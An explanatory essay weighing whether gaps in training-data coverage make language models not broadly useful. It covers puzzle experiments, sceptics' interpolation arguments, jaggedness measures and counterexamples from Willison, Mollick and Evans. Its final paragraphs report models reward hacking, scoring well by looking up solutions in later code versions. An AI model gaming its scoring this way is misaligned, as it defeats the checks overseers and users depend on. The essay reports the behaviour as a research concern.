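# Do Gaps in Training-Data Coverage Show That Language Models Are Not Broadly Useful?

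## The argument and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its abilities come from its training data, so it tends to do well on subjects, languages and tasks that are common in that data, and worse on those that are rare. Some people conclude that language models are of little use for anything the data doesn't cover well. Others reply that a model with uneven abilities can still be worth using for most purposes, or that developers and users can close the gaps.

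*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a toy experiment that isolates the effect. Bhatia trained a small network of the type behind ChatGPT only on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. The training data consisted of a million randomly scrambled boards, each followed by a move-by-move solution from another program. The network then solved 99.9% of 3,000 new scrambled boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from finished, it made a few wrong moves and then lost by trying to move a blocked tile. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved. The network assigned its opening mistakes a probability of more than 97%, so its probabilities did not indicate that these moves were wrong.

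Only about one arrangement in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million randomly scrambled training boards probably included none that easy. *Coverage* is how much of a model's training material bears on a given task. It was ample for scrambled boards and close to zero for nearly finished ones. A *capability gap* is the difference between a model's performance on a well-covered task and on a comparable task with little coverage. In the puzzle, the model scored 99.9% on scrambled boards but failed on the easiest ones.

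Computer scientists would call those easy boards *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the network's training data. The term is incomplete until someone specifies how they differ. Every solution in Bhatia's data passed through a board one move from finished, so in one sense the data contained that position a million times, but no game in the data started there.

### Where coverage comes from

Commercial models get their coverage in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model receives a passage with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains. A separate program then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make the actual next word more likely. Repeating this over web pages, books and transcripts gives the model extensive coverage of subjects people have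 written a lot about.

*Post-training* comes afterwards and strengthens selected skills, either with chosen examples or by rewarding successful attempts. Developers can use it to create coverage, and Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, attributes the recent leap in programming and mathematics to this. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof, so a model can practise such tasks at enormous scale, and the skill carries over to real ones. The web is also full of advice on selling, but nobody can simulate a customer well enough for a model to practise on. The amount of text on a subject is therefore a poor guide to its coverage. Outsiders have little else to go on because, as Gaynor complains in *Generality*, developers publish too little about their training data for anyone to check.

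Relevant material can also reach a model after training. In *in-context learning*, the model picks up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and try again. Its *harness* is the software that supplies the tools, files, memory and feedback. Willison (2026), in *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, recalls that a couple of years earlier models gave much better help with Python and JavaScript than with less common languages. With recent models in good harnesses, Willison no longer sees much difference. The agent reads the documentation of a brand-new tool, or studies examples in private code, then tests its own output and fixes it. The puzzle network had no documentation to read and could not retry. Willison's account is one programmer's experience, in a field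 where tests quickly expose mistakes, but it means that a verdict on a model without a harness may not hold for the same model inside one.

### The argument in steps

Programmers were making the argument before agents became common. AkitaOnRails' *when llms dont work for coding a more realistic use case* (2025) is a blog post by a programmer whom several models had just disappointed. Its theory was that models reproduce code that appeared repeatedly in their training, and that recent libraries and very new languages are their weak point. Stretched to cover all kinds of work, the reasoning goes like this:

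1. A model's performance rises and falls with coverage.
2. Where coverage is thin, performance is poor.
3. Much of what people need done lies where coverage is thin, or people cannot tell when their task lies there.
4. So the models are not broadly useful.

The first and second steps are different claims, though easily confused. A model that scored 99% on familiar work and 90% on unfamiliar work would support the first but not the second. The fall is sometimes steep; for example, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) found that top models solved every problem in Python but at most 11% in deliberately obscure programming languages. That result doesn't show whether such a steep fall is typical of the tasks people ask models to do.

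The third step depends on what people need, so no test of a model alone can establish it. Someone who wanted randomly scrambled puzzles solved could use Bhatia's network for a lifetime without encountering its gap, but the same network, with the same test results, would be worthless to someone using easy boards to teach a child.

Not being able to tell where a model does badly could keep it from being broadly useful even if thinly covered tasks were fairly rare, because users would have to check everything or accept the occasional disaster. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates this with a bridge whose pylons stand for the things a model has learned and whose planks sag more the further apart the pylons are. Suppose spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 80% of the distance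 on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate 6 metres and cannot see the pylons should stay off, even though the bridge looks safe from the engineer's average. If the walker could see the pylons, they could use the short spans and avoid the long ones.

The arithmetic assumes that tasks fall evenly along the bridge, which is doubtful. People write more about the things they need often, so their questions may cluster near the pylons and meet the long spans less often than one would expect from the 6.8. But a person with unusual needs could spend nearly all day on the long spans.

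### Why "useful" is relative

"Capable" describes a model in relation to a task. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. This definition does not depend on who is asking or why. A single failed item does not show that a model lacks a capability, since the failure may come from ambiguous wording or an error in reading the model's answer.

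"Useful" does depend on that. In Gans's model a correct answer is worth *B* to the user, the user's alternative is worth *B*₀, the expected squared error on the task is σ², and each unit of error costs *c*. The model is worth using when

*B* − *B*₀ − *c*σ² > 0, or equivalently σ² < (*B* − *B*₀)/*c*.

The model's capability affects the result only through σ². Suppose it translates a letter from a foreign language, with *B* = 10 and σ² = 0.5. A tenant who wants only the gist and knows nobody who reads the language might have *B*₀ = 2 and *c* = 4, and would gain 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 by using the model. A lawyer who must put the letter before a court and has a translator in the office might have *B*₀ = 8 and *c* = 20, and would get 10 − 8 − 10 = −8. They could therefore disagree about whether the same model is useful for the same letter, and both be right.

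A model is *broadly useful* if it is worth using on many kinds of task that people want done, even after accounting for its errors and the effort of checking its work. "Many" is vague, so two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model is broadly useful.

How much harm a model's errors do also depends on its *reliability*, meaning how consistently it gets a task right over repeated attempts and slight variations, rather than whether it can do the task at all. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes whether a system's confidence predicts its failures and how much harm the failures do. Its measure of consistency can distinguish between systems with the same average score. Each task is run several times to find its success rate *p*, and (2*p* − 1)² is then averaged over the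 tasks. Suppose two assistants are both right 70% of the time. One that always succeeds at seven tasks out of ten and always fails at the other three scores 1, while one with a 70% chance on every task scores 0.16. A user can learn which three tasks to withhold from the first assistant, but can't do the same with the second because it is equally likely to fail at any of them.

### Three conclusions that people run together

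People who accept some version of the argument often draw one of three conclusions and then defend another: that models are useless outside the domains their training covers, that they lack general intelligence, or that nobody can trust them to work unsupervised. None of these is quite the same as the claim that models are not broadly useful. A model that was useless outside its covered domains could still be broadly useful if those domains were wide enough.

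The three are also independent of one another. For example, a translation office that handles a lot of French and an occasional document in a language with very little written text might try three models.

- A model with the all-round intelligence of a bright graduate could learn the rare language from a grammar in a month. The office needs the document tonight and employs someone who reads it, so outside French the model is no use. It hands such documents back untouched, and the office can safely leave it running alone.
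- A model that does nothing except translate has no general intelligence by anyone's standard. Yet it produces serviceable drafts even in the rare language, which its training hardly included, and it marks every sentence it could not render. It too can run alone.
- A model that can take on almost any intellectual task, familiar or not, and match a good professional would earn its keep on every document. But one translation in fifty contains an invented clause with nothing to mark it, so a person has to read them all.

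The last of these is nearest to how some enthusiastic users describe real systems. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, called the leading models of April 2025 a "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence) (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that finding out where they worked often took human expertise. His view had shifted slightly by November 2026, when he judged a new Anthropic model "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He thought its shortfalls were no longer simple errors and were harder to describe.

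Whether a model counts as generally intelligent depends heavily on the test. Mollick asks whether it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and a model could in principle pass through broad coverage alone. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a forum post from 2024, asks instead for careful step-by-step thinking in *novel* situations, so coverage of familiar tasks does not count. The post also treats generality as a matter of degree and notes that people are not fully general either, since hardly anyone can play seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe in their head. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, about models from early 2025, applies a similar standard. Its author was certain that training on the failed tasks would fix the failures, and took the need for such training as the evidence against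 generality. That may be a fair argument about intelligence, but it is a weak one about usefulness, because a user who needs one of those tasks done will be content with a model that has trained on it.

### Jaggedness

*Jaggedness* is the usual word for an uneven profile of abilities, strong on some hard tasks and weak on some that people find easy. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, credits "jagged intelligence" to Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the image back to a September 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and others. That paper described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem no harder. Karpathy used his phrase in a July 2024 post, giving the example of a model that got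 wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Mollick replied within minutes, pointing out the earlier paper, and Karpathy conceded that it might have been the source.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that people are jagged too. They therefore propose an index that measures a model's unevenness against the usual human pattern. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth. By their figures, an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about two standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and about one below it on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor scored above average on both.

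Jaggedness is thus measured against people, while a capability gap is measured between well-covered and thinly covered tasks, so a weakness can be one without being the other. John August (2026) found that models able to work alone for hours on security flaws were, as of July 2026, very bad at jigsaw puzzles. The cause might be thin data or the way the models handle images. The practical danger, according to Morris and colleagues, is that users who watch a model do something brilliant may wrongly assume it is at least competent at other tasks.

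### What the two sides dispute

Much of the disagreement is about why models do poorly on tasks with little training data. These tasks are often inherently harder, or come with worse tools and fewer ways to check an answer, so a low score does not by itself show that the lack of data caused it. People also disagree about whether models can adapt by using a manual, some examples and a chance to test their output to make up for what training left out. Willison's experience suggests they can, at least in software.

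A model can serve most people well and still fail those whose language or trade has left little written record, and an average over all users will barely reflect these failures. People also disagree about how much real work models can do. Lee thinks almost every white-collar profession involves dealing with other people and the wider world in ways no training environment can reproduce, and doubts that the upheaval in programming will spread to other professions by 2028.

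Finally, people disagree about whether anyone can foresee the failures. One of the people Metz quotes says "it is not easy to tell" when the systems will fail at things a human can do. Gaynor saw the same model write a flawless music player and then fail badly on a code library. Gaynor suspects that the tasks a model does well or badly do not fit categories people would recognise. If that is right, users will have to learn which tasks a model does badly by testing it on their own work, one kind of task at a time.

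## The view that models are weak wherever their training data is thin

The best-known sceptics think models do badly on unfamiliar tasks because of the way neural networks learn, so more data widens the range of tasks they can handle but doesn't remove the limit. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, a blog post from June 2025, the cognitive scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus traces his version of this claim to 1998. In his early experiments, he tested small networks, predecessors of today's models, on simple arithmetic and on predicting sentences. The networks handled new examples that resembled their training data but failed on examples that didn't.

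### Interpolation and extrapolation

*Interpolation* means estimating a value that lies between known examples, and *extrapolation* means estimating one that lies beyond them. For example, a program that cannot multiply might have a table of the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and estimate other squares by drawing a straight line through the two nearest entries. For the square of 6.5, it goes halfway between 36 and 49 and returns 42.5, which is close to the correct answer of 42.25. For the square of 20, it extends the line through 81 and 100 and returns 290 instead of 400. For the square of 100, it returns 1,810 instead of 10,000.

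If the program's table runs up to a million, the program still can't multiply, but it is exactly right on every whole number in the table. Anyone who tests it on a few hundred everyday problems will conclude that it can calculate squares. Asking for the square of two million would reveal that it can't, because the answer would be about a quarter too low, but most people would never ask for that.

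A language model is far more complicated than a table, but Marcus's examples follow the same pattern. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* (2024), he recalls working with the psychologist Steven Pinker in the early 1990s on how children learn the English past tense. A network that relies on similarity can guess that a new verb behaves like the verbs it sounds like. Pinker's counterexample was the sentence "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev." No other verb sounds like that one, yet English speakers easily add the "-ed" because they have a rule that works for any verb. Marcus thinks neural networks have no good way to learn such general rules. He makes the same point about a self-driving car that encountered an overturned double trailer. A driver needs only the rule against running into big things, but the car's software may have needed pictures of trailers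 lying on their sides.

*"Math is hard" — if you are an LLM* (Marcus, 2023) gives an example closer to the table of squares. A language model trained on 50 million arithmetic records still got multiplications wrong. Marcus remarked that a score of 70% would be great for free throws in basketball but terrible for multiplication.

### Why a huge training set hides the limit

Jeremy Howard, who helped to invent large language models in 2018, made the argument about scale in a podcast interview released in March 2026. He thinks models extrapolate badly, but he doesn't think anyone knows yet how far interpolation can go, because the training data is so vast and can be combined in so many ways. A model that has learned a thousand subjects and a thousand kinds of document can produce a million pairings, most of which nobody has written. A sonnet about pension law would be new and might look creative,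 even though the model had seen both sonnets and pension law in training.

Howard's own example was a C compiler that Anthropic's model Claude had written in the Rust programming language. Some people thought Claude must have built it from scratch, since it had no access to another compiler's code while it worked. Howard replied that the code of a leading C compiler was in the training data many times over. Claude had reproduced a design choice that the compiler's creator now considers a mistake and that no other compiler shares. In Howard's view, the model had translated a known thing into a different style.

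If interpolation can look like reasoning, researchers need a test that separates them. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares the problem to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may once have tested a candidate's reasoning, but now it mostly shows whether the candidate has studied interview questions. Kambhampati calls what models do "universal approximate retrieval". A model rebuilds a likely answer word by word instead of looking up a stored one, so it can produce new text but can also garble text it has seen.

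His group gave GPT-4 problems from Blocks World, a classic exercise in planning how to stack blocks, and about 30% of its plans were correct. The researchers then renamed the actions and objects but kept the logic the same. Conventional planning programs had no trouble with the new names, but GPT-4's score fell sharply. This is better evidence than a low score on a rare task, because the renamed problems were logically no harder, though it comes from a 2023 model.

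François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, distinguishes having a skill from being able to acquire a new one. A model can learn thousands of skills in training and still be poor at learning another. In a March 2026 interview (*A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, Fast Company Middle East), he said that models know more than a person does but have "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time". He was explaining why they struggled with his newest test, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar video games without instructions.

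Howard thinks models are superb at recombining knowledge, while Chollet thinks they are bad at it, but they may have different tasks in mind. Someone who asks for a C compiler in Rust has already named the two things to combine, whereas a player in an unknown game has to work out what is relevant. A lot of office work that is new to a model is probably more like the compiler than the game, so models could still be useful in most offices even if Chollet is right about intelligence.

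### Models that write out their reasoning

Kambhampati's view shifted in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first of the *reasoning models*, which produce long intermediate text before they answer. Most earlier models had solved none of the renamed Blocks World problems without an example, but o1 solved some. Kambhampati's group published the results in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), under the heading "From Approximate Retrieval to Approximate Reasoning". Both papers called o1 "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". Chollet's view shifted after OpenAI announced results for a newer model, o3, in December 2024. The next month he wrote, in a post that Willison reproduced, that a system able to pass ARC-AGI-1, the first of his tests, had "non-zero fluid intelligence" and was no longer relying on memorised skill alone.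 He added that passing showed little about how intelligent the system was.

By July 2026, when he was interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati had partly returned to his earlier view. He now sees reasoning models as ordinary language models with more specific training. He thinks they still do approximate retrieval, which is somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. One of his reasons is a 2025 experiment in which his lab replaced a model's correct intermediate steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. He compares the intermediate text to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. The experiment is good evidence that the written steps may not be how the model reaches its answer, but it doesn't show how reliable its answers are on unfamiliar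 problems.

In a 2025 study, Apple researchers gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Four discs take 15 moves and eight take 255. According to Marcus, Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and the eight-disc version almost never, and giving a model the solution method did not help. He took this as one more breakdown outside the training distribution. But he also pointed out that the web is full of code that solves the puzzle, so the puzzle itself was well covered. The data may have lacked long solutions written out move by move. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.

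Models that work in steps may not generalise by interpolation. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) defines pattern recognition as giving similar outputs for similar inputs, and argues that reasoning models generalise very differently. If each step depends only on the current state of the problem, a model can combine familiar steps into an unfamiliar solution, much as a driver who knows every junction in a city can follow a route that nobody has driven before.

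*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) found that a model which writes all its steps into one growing text collapsed on problems only modestly longer than those in training. The paper attributes this to patterns in the surrounding text that predict the right answer during training only by accident. A model that saw only the part of the problem it was working on stayed accurate on much longer problems. The collapse supports the sceptics' claim that models break down outside their training data. But because a change of design let a model handle much longer problems, the result counts against the idea that this breakdown follows from the way neural networks learn.

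### What the sceptics conclude about usefulness

None of the four thinks that models are useless. In a February 2024 remark reposted by Willison (2024), Chollet called them "a big curve fit to a very large dataset", but said the curve "can be tremendously useful" for automating a known task that matches the training data. He thinks a model can be useful on fixed, familiar tasks without being intelligent. Howard made a similar point in 2026, saying that the difference between real and pretended intelligence doesn't matter as long as you stay where the pretence works. A model types about 90% of his new code, though he says this hasn't made him much more productive because typing wasn't what slowed him down.

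In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati's group complained about "unwarranted pessimism" as well as unwarranted optimism. They proposed that the model suggest a plan and a separate, reliable program check it. If the plan fails, the checker sends back a criticism and the model tries again. Nobody has to trust the model, because a plan counts as correct only when the checker has passed it.

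*Mean Articulation Machines*, a Strategy Science article that cites work from 2025, follows the same pattern. It argues that models favour whatever is most frequent in their training data, but still recommends them as powerful assistants for most of the business strategy tasks it considers. So to conclude that models are useless, sceptics also need a claim about how much work falls outside what the models know.

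Marcus comes closest to making one. In 2024 he wrote that an entire industry "will collapse" because people had not understood how badly models handle unusual cases. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, written on 13 November 2026 as AI companies' share prices fell, Marcus (2026) cited many studies showing a lack of return on investment and said the systems were still poor at following instructions. He conceded that the high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. But in June 2025 he had written that models would have uses for at least the next decade, especially in coding, brainstorming and writing.

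Much of what Marcus says in 2026 is about money, and a technology can ruin its investors and still benefit its customers. One reason he expects poor profits is that competition has pushed prices down, which makes the models a better deal for users.

### Predictions that events have overtaken

The date of each example matters. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) reports that Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most no longer held or had become much weaker. A sceptic can answer that developers patch the published examples without fixing the underlying weakness. Chollet made a similar argument in an August 2024 talk, according to the forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, which describes him as attributing progress in weak areas to "superficial, brittle fixes".

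Chollet made a more specific prediction in June 2024, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% on his ARC test within a year. He added that a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be using memorisation. Seven months later, he wrote about what solving the test meant and granted that it took more than memory. His broader view changed little. According to the abstract of one of his talks (Chollet, 2025, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*), large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

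*Mean Articulation Machines* described novel scientific breakthroughs as "currently out of reach" because of inherent limitations in the models' architecture. Such breakthroughs have since happened in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians think the proof is correct, though they told NPR that they had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

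Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that it would carry over to other fields. Alpöge had guided the work for months, with help from Lean, a program that checks proofs, and from a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine has nothing comparable, and Marcus may well be right about that.

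The proofs are harder to explain if models only retrieve and interpolate, because nobody had written them before. Howard had said in March 2026, based on what mathematicians told him, that AI solved some smaller open problems by combining closely related results. Describing the newer proofs the same way would mean that much of what human mathematicians do is also interpolation. Critics already object that sceptics decide what counts as outside the distribution only after a model has failed.

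### The best case for the strong conclusion

None of the four draws the strong conclusion that models are not broadly useful because their training data has gaps, but their work could be used to make a respectable argument for it.

The argument starts from the premise that ordinary work often includes something unfamiliar. Each odd situation is rare, but a job has many steps. If a job has 20 steps, and each has a 5% chance of involving something the training data barely contains, the chance that every step is familiar is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So about 64% of such jobs include at least one unfamiliar step. The unfamiliar steps may also matter most. Howard finds models terrible at designing anything that people haven't designed many times before, and design is a larger part of his work than typing.

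Models often give no warning when they reach such a step. Howard says that several times a day he sees a model go from very clever to missing basic facts about how the world works. When he asks for a new design, he gets one for something that looks similar on the surface, which can be worse than no answer. Kambhampati describes plans that look reasonable to a layperson but fail when somebody tries to carry them out, and cites people who bought AI-generated travel guides and discovered this problem on their trips. In two 2023 studies from his lab, asking models to check their own work made performance worse, because the models approved bad solutions and rejected good ones.

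Buyers also can't easily protect themselves by trying a model out first. Marcus warns that a model may pass an easy test, such as a Tower of Hanoi with four discs, and lead the buyer to think it has a general solution. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, according to Quanta Magazine, found that reasoning models did very well on a set of visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". A company that tests a model on typical cases from its own files can be misled in much the same way, because the training data is most likely to cover typical cases.

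Together, these can make the model use more time than it saves. Suppose the 20-step job takes a person 60 minutes, the model produces a draft at once, and one bad step spoils the whole draft, so the person has to start again. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average job takes 40 + 0.64 × 60, or about 78 minutes, which is longer than doing it without the model. If checking takes 10 minutes, the average falls to about 48 minutes, and the model is worth using even though its training data has the same gaps.

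The assumption that one bad step ruins everything is harsh, since people can often repair a draft. But the example shows that a model's usefulness depends heavily on how easy its work is to check. Machines can often check code and mathematical proofs easily, and Kambhampati, like Lee, thinks this is why models have improved so much in those fields. In brainstorming, a bad suggestion does little harm because the reader can ignore it. The strong conclusion is most plausible for work in which unfamiliar cases are common, mistakes are serious and checking takes nearly as long as doing the job. It would hold in general only if most of the work people want done were like that.

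## The views that uneven models are still useful and that the gaps can be closed

Some people who reject the strong conclusion think a tool with gaps can still be worth using. Others think the gaps are temporary, because developers and users can fill them. A person can hold either view without the other. A lawyer might find today's models very useful for correspondence but expect them never to master an obscure branch of maritime law, while a sheep farmer might find them useless this year but expect the next version to be useful.

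### Useful despite the gaps

In *Are better models better?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) describes asking ChatGPT how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. ChatGPT gave a wrong figure, then a different wrong figure when he pointed it to the census. It still failed when he uploaded the document and explained where to look. He was most bothered that he couldn't have spotted the error without looking up the answer himself.

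Evans still thought the models were useful. He argued that important new technologies tend to be bad at whatever mattered most to the previous generation. An early Apple II computer could not run without interruption for as long as a mainframe, but people bought it for other things. Evans thought language models were already doing well in software and marketing, where mistakes are easy to see or there is no single right answer. He compared this kind of automation to having 100 interns. Somebody has to check their work, and some of it will be bad, but that is still much better than doing everything yourself.

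He was optimistic, but he could not use a model at all for a task if the answer could be wrong in an important way and he would have to repeat the work to check it. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since that test, but this limit doesn't depend on the version. The work of checking also decided whether the 20-step job was worth giving to a model.

The Apple II is also a flattering comparison, because people remember the machines that succeeded. Evans made this point himself years earlier in *Not even wrong*. He wrote that calling a technology a toy is a bad way to predict anything, and that replying that many great things once looked like toys is equally bad. By February 2026 he was more critical of the industry. In a passage that Willison reposted, he discussed OpenAI's complaint about a "capability gap" between what models can do and what people do with them. Evans suspected that this was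 a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI's product didn't clearly fit what customers want.

More recent evidence comes from Ethan Mollick, who in November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 several jobs that its training probably covered thinly. One job was to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. As far as Mollick could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six playable games on the first try.

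Another job was to recreate a famously demanding literature course, with 6,000 pages of reading, that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick thinks the result would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But the first version was dull, though accurate, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, the model wrote confident readings that ignored what Auden had said about the poem. Mollick had to point out each problem, which the model then fixed within minutes.

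Mollick classes these faults as problems of taste and judgment, though he isn't sure whether they show a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted. They don't look like gaps in training-data coverage, since the web is full of literary criticism. They matter less to Mollick than they would to many people, because he could see that the course was dull, while someone who couldn't would have published the first version.

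His verdict of "almost" AGI is also limited by his definition, which leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and he notes that in most jobs using a computer is only one task among many. When he told the model to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issue. He stopped there, partly because he worried that customers would pay and get nothing good in return. He suspected that a few hours of human work a week would fill the gap. Mollick (2026) had made a similar point two months earlier in *The Overhang*, where he judged that existing models could already transform large parts of the economy and could reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". His case for usefulness therefore assumes a person who knows how to guide the models.

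In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, rejects as hype both the claim that language models will lead to AGI within a few years and the claim that they are only good for demonstrations. He writes that earlier programs each learned a single task, such as predicting house prices or playing Go, while one language model can help with a wide range of tasks because the public web covers so many subjects. Language models are still far less general than people. Ng says that a model trained on the whole public web struggles with some writing styles that many editors could pick up, and cannot reliably use simple websites.

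Ng expects rapid progress anyway, as does the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026). In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert says he thinks models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years without becoming "dramatically different in nature". On both views, models can be useful without becoming general.

### The comparison with human experts

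Human expertise is narrow too, and people build it through exposure. A surgeon who has seen thousands of operations may never have seen a corporate tax return, but nobody calls the surgeon useless for that. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, make this argument about people in general. They think evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the best chess player in history but is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. They point out that humanity is still "quite useful", so an AI does not have to be general to be useful either.

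Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the paper's four authors, had already called human generality an illusion on a podcast. According to The Decoder, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Hassabis thinks the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so in practice people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This dispute hardly matters to the question of usefulness, because a hospital pays a surgeon for the operations the surgeon can do now.

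But the surgeon example shows only that something narrow can be useful, not that it can be *broadly* useful. Surgeons don't need to know about tax because their patients can go to an accountant. People ask the same language model about both, so it is more like a large firm with a specialist in every field, some of whom are only pretending to be experts. The firm might still be worth hiring, but a client would want to know which specialists those are.

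It is usually easy to find out what a person doesn't know. Most surgeons will tell you that they don't know tax law. People can be overconfident, especially close to their own field, but few would fill in a stranger's tax return without mentioning that they lacked the expertise. Models give such warnings less consistently. When Evans put his census question to Claude instead of ChatGPT, it declined to answer, with a warning that it would probably make something up. Mollick's much newer model interpreted the poems without any such warning.

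Credentials help people who can't judge an expert for themselves. A medical licence is informative partly because human abilities tend to be correlated, so someone who has passed the surgical exams can almost certainly also read a chart and count the swabs. A model's exam score is weaker evidence about tasks the exam left out. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick noted that models could be superhuman at diagnosis and very good at hard mathematics, yet bad at fairly simple visual puzzles or at running a vending machine.

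People also learn on the job. A new secretary who hears once that the firm never writes to a certain client on a Friday will normally remember it. A model's weights stay the same between training runs, so it needs the instruction every time, either in its prompt or in a file that its harness loads. Goldfeder and colleagues defend narrowness, but they also care about this ability to learn. They want researchers to stop aiming for generality and instead measure how quickly a system learns a new task and how wide its range of learnable tasks is. By that standard, a surgeon who could retrain as an accountant in five years might still beat a model that needs its developer to retrain it.

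Models have an advantage over human experts in how widely a skill can be shared. Training a surgeon takes many years and produces one surgeon, who will eventually retire, whereas a skill that a developer trains into a model is available to every user. But the model's gaps are also the same for every user, so asking a second copy for its opinion adds little.

### Ways to fill a gap

The oldest way to add coverage is to train on more text. If one web page in ten million is about a certain rare disease, a billion pages contain about 100 on it and a hundred billion contain about 10,000. More text therefore helps with subjects that are rarely written about, but not with knowledge that nobody has written down. Ng also says that progress became harder once developers had used nearly all the open information on the web.

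Developers then turned to targeted data. Ng explains that for a niche in finance or healthcare, researchers find or generate a lot of material, remove duplicates and poor text, and paraphrase the rest. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that such work accounts for much of the recent improvement in models. Millidge compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later and far better model with a nearly identical design, and credits the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's larger and more carefully targeted data. Millidge says this is a judgment from experience, not a measurement. Selecting data in this way gives a model new gaps, but in subjects few people need. For example, Llama 2 probably knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008.

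In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, such as making a table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel. A program, or another model with a marking scheme, scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful strategies more likely. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked 18 people in this business how it works. If every attempt at a task fails, the model learns nothing from it, because there is no success to reinforce. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on skills that a model already shows occasionally. For anything harder, a developer may have to begin with easier tasks or worked examples.

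The scoring can also go wrong. Models sometimes get a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution in a later version of the code they are supposed to repair. Barber and Denain's interviewees named this as a top concern. One researcher at an AI lab also complained that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. A skill a model learns in a buggy copy may not work on the real site.

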